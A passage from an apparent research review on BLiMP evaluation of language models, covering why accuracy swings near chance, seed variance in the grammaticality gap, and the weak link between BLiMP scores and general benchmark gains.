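These results on BLiMP concern accuracy, and the gap may be steadier or less steady. If the gaps in a paradigm follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a small change Δ*m* in the mean changes accuracy by about

$$\Delta A\approx\frac{\Delta m}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This height is 0.40 when accuracy is 50% and 0.05 when accuracy is 98%, so the same small change in the gap moves accuracy over seven times as much near chance. Suppose that the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their mean moves from −0.05 to +0.05 between two checkpoints. Accuracy jumps from 31% to 69%, although the model has gone only from a slight preference for the ungrammatical sentences to a slight preference for the grammatical ones.

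This could be one reason accuracy is so unstable on difficult phenomena. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 phenomena and reports that most results barely depended on the seed, while the few phenomena with larger disagreements tended to have lower accuracy. But its measure is designed to shrink differences near or below chance, so it can't show how much wrong preferences vary between seeds.

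There is little direct evidence on the gap itself because Manna and colleagues used only one seed. The closest evidence comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which used a different task, a forced choice involving a repeated name. All nine versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model went through a period of below-chance accuracy. At the lowest point, the six runs whose results are listed individually had average log-probability differences from −0.69 to −1.51, so the wrong preference was reproducible but its size varied by more than a factor of two. Two runs had the same accuracy, 30.7%, but differences of −0.69 and −1.07, so runs with equal accuracy can differ in the size of the preference.

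*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses a measure that could help here. It compares how models with different seeds divide a BLiMP pair's combined probability between the two sentences. If one model gives the grammatical sentence 90% and another gives it 60%, both rank the pair correctly, but the measure still captures the difference in how strongly they prefer it.

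Researchers have not yet measured the gap's noise directly, so for now anyone using the gap to guide training should calculate its standard deviation across neighbouring checkpoints and across seeds. A strongly negative gap that persists across checkpoints and seeds is a reasonable basis for trying an intervention if the sentences are well matched, but a small change of sign at one checkpoint is not.

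### Grammar and general performance

Even a steady syntactic score may be a poor guide to whether a model is improving overall. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, the warm-up raised the average score on general benchmarks in 11 of the 12 comparisons. That gain exceeded the average's variation between checkpoints in ten comparisons, while the gain on BLiMP exceeded its variation in only one.

BLiMP scores and general benchmark scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. After 100 billion tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model with the warm-up scored 64.4% on BLiMP and 59.1% on the general benchmarks, while the model without it scored 79.9% and 57.5%. This is one checkpoint from one pair of runs, so the BLiMP deficit may be temporary. In another pair, a deficit of 10.3 points at 42 billion tokens had shrunk to 1.2 by 63 billion. But in both pairs, choosing the model with the higher BLiMP score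 would have meant choosing the one with the lower general average.

Yamaguchi and colleagues think the warm-up mainly teaches a model to find and reuse information from much earlier in a text. Models given the warm-up were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, and their largest general gains were on tasks that depend on the preceding passage. BLiMP can't measure this ability because its sentences are short and the model reads each one separately.

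BLiMP also becomes less useful for separating strong models from weak ones as scores rise. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's comparison, GPT-2 Small scored 80.1% after training on 10 billion tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 84.2%, although Llama is far more capable at almost everything else. Developers choosing a training text or method therefore need separate tests of the abilities they care about, even if they use the gap to monitor grammar.
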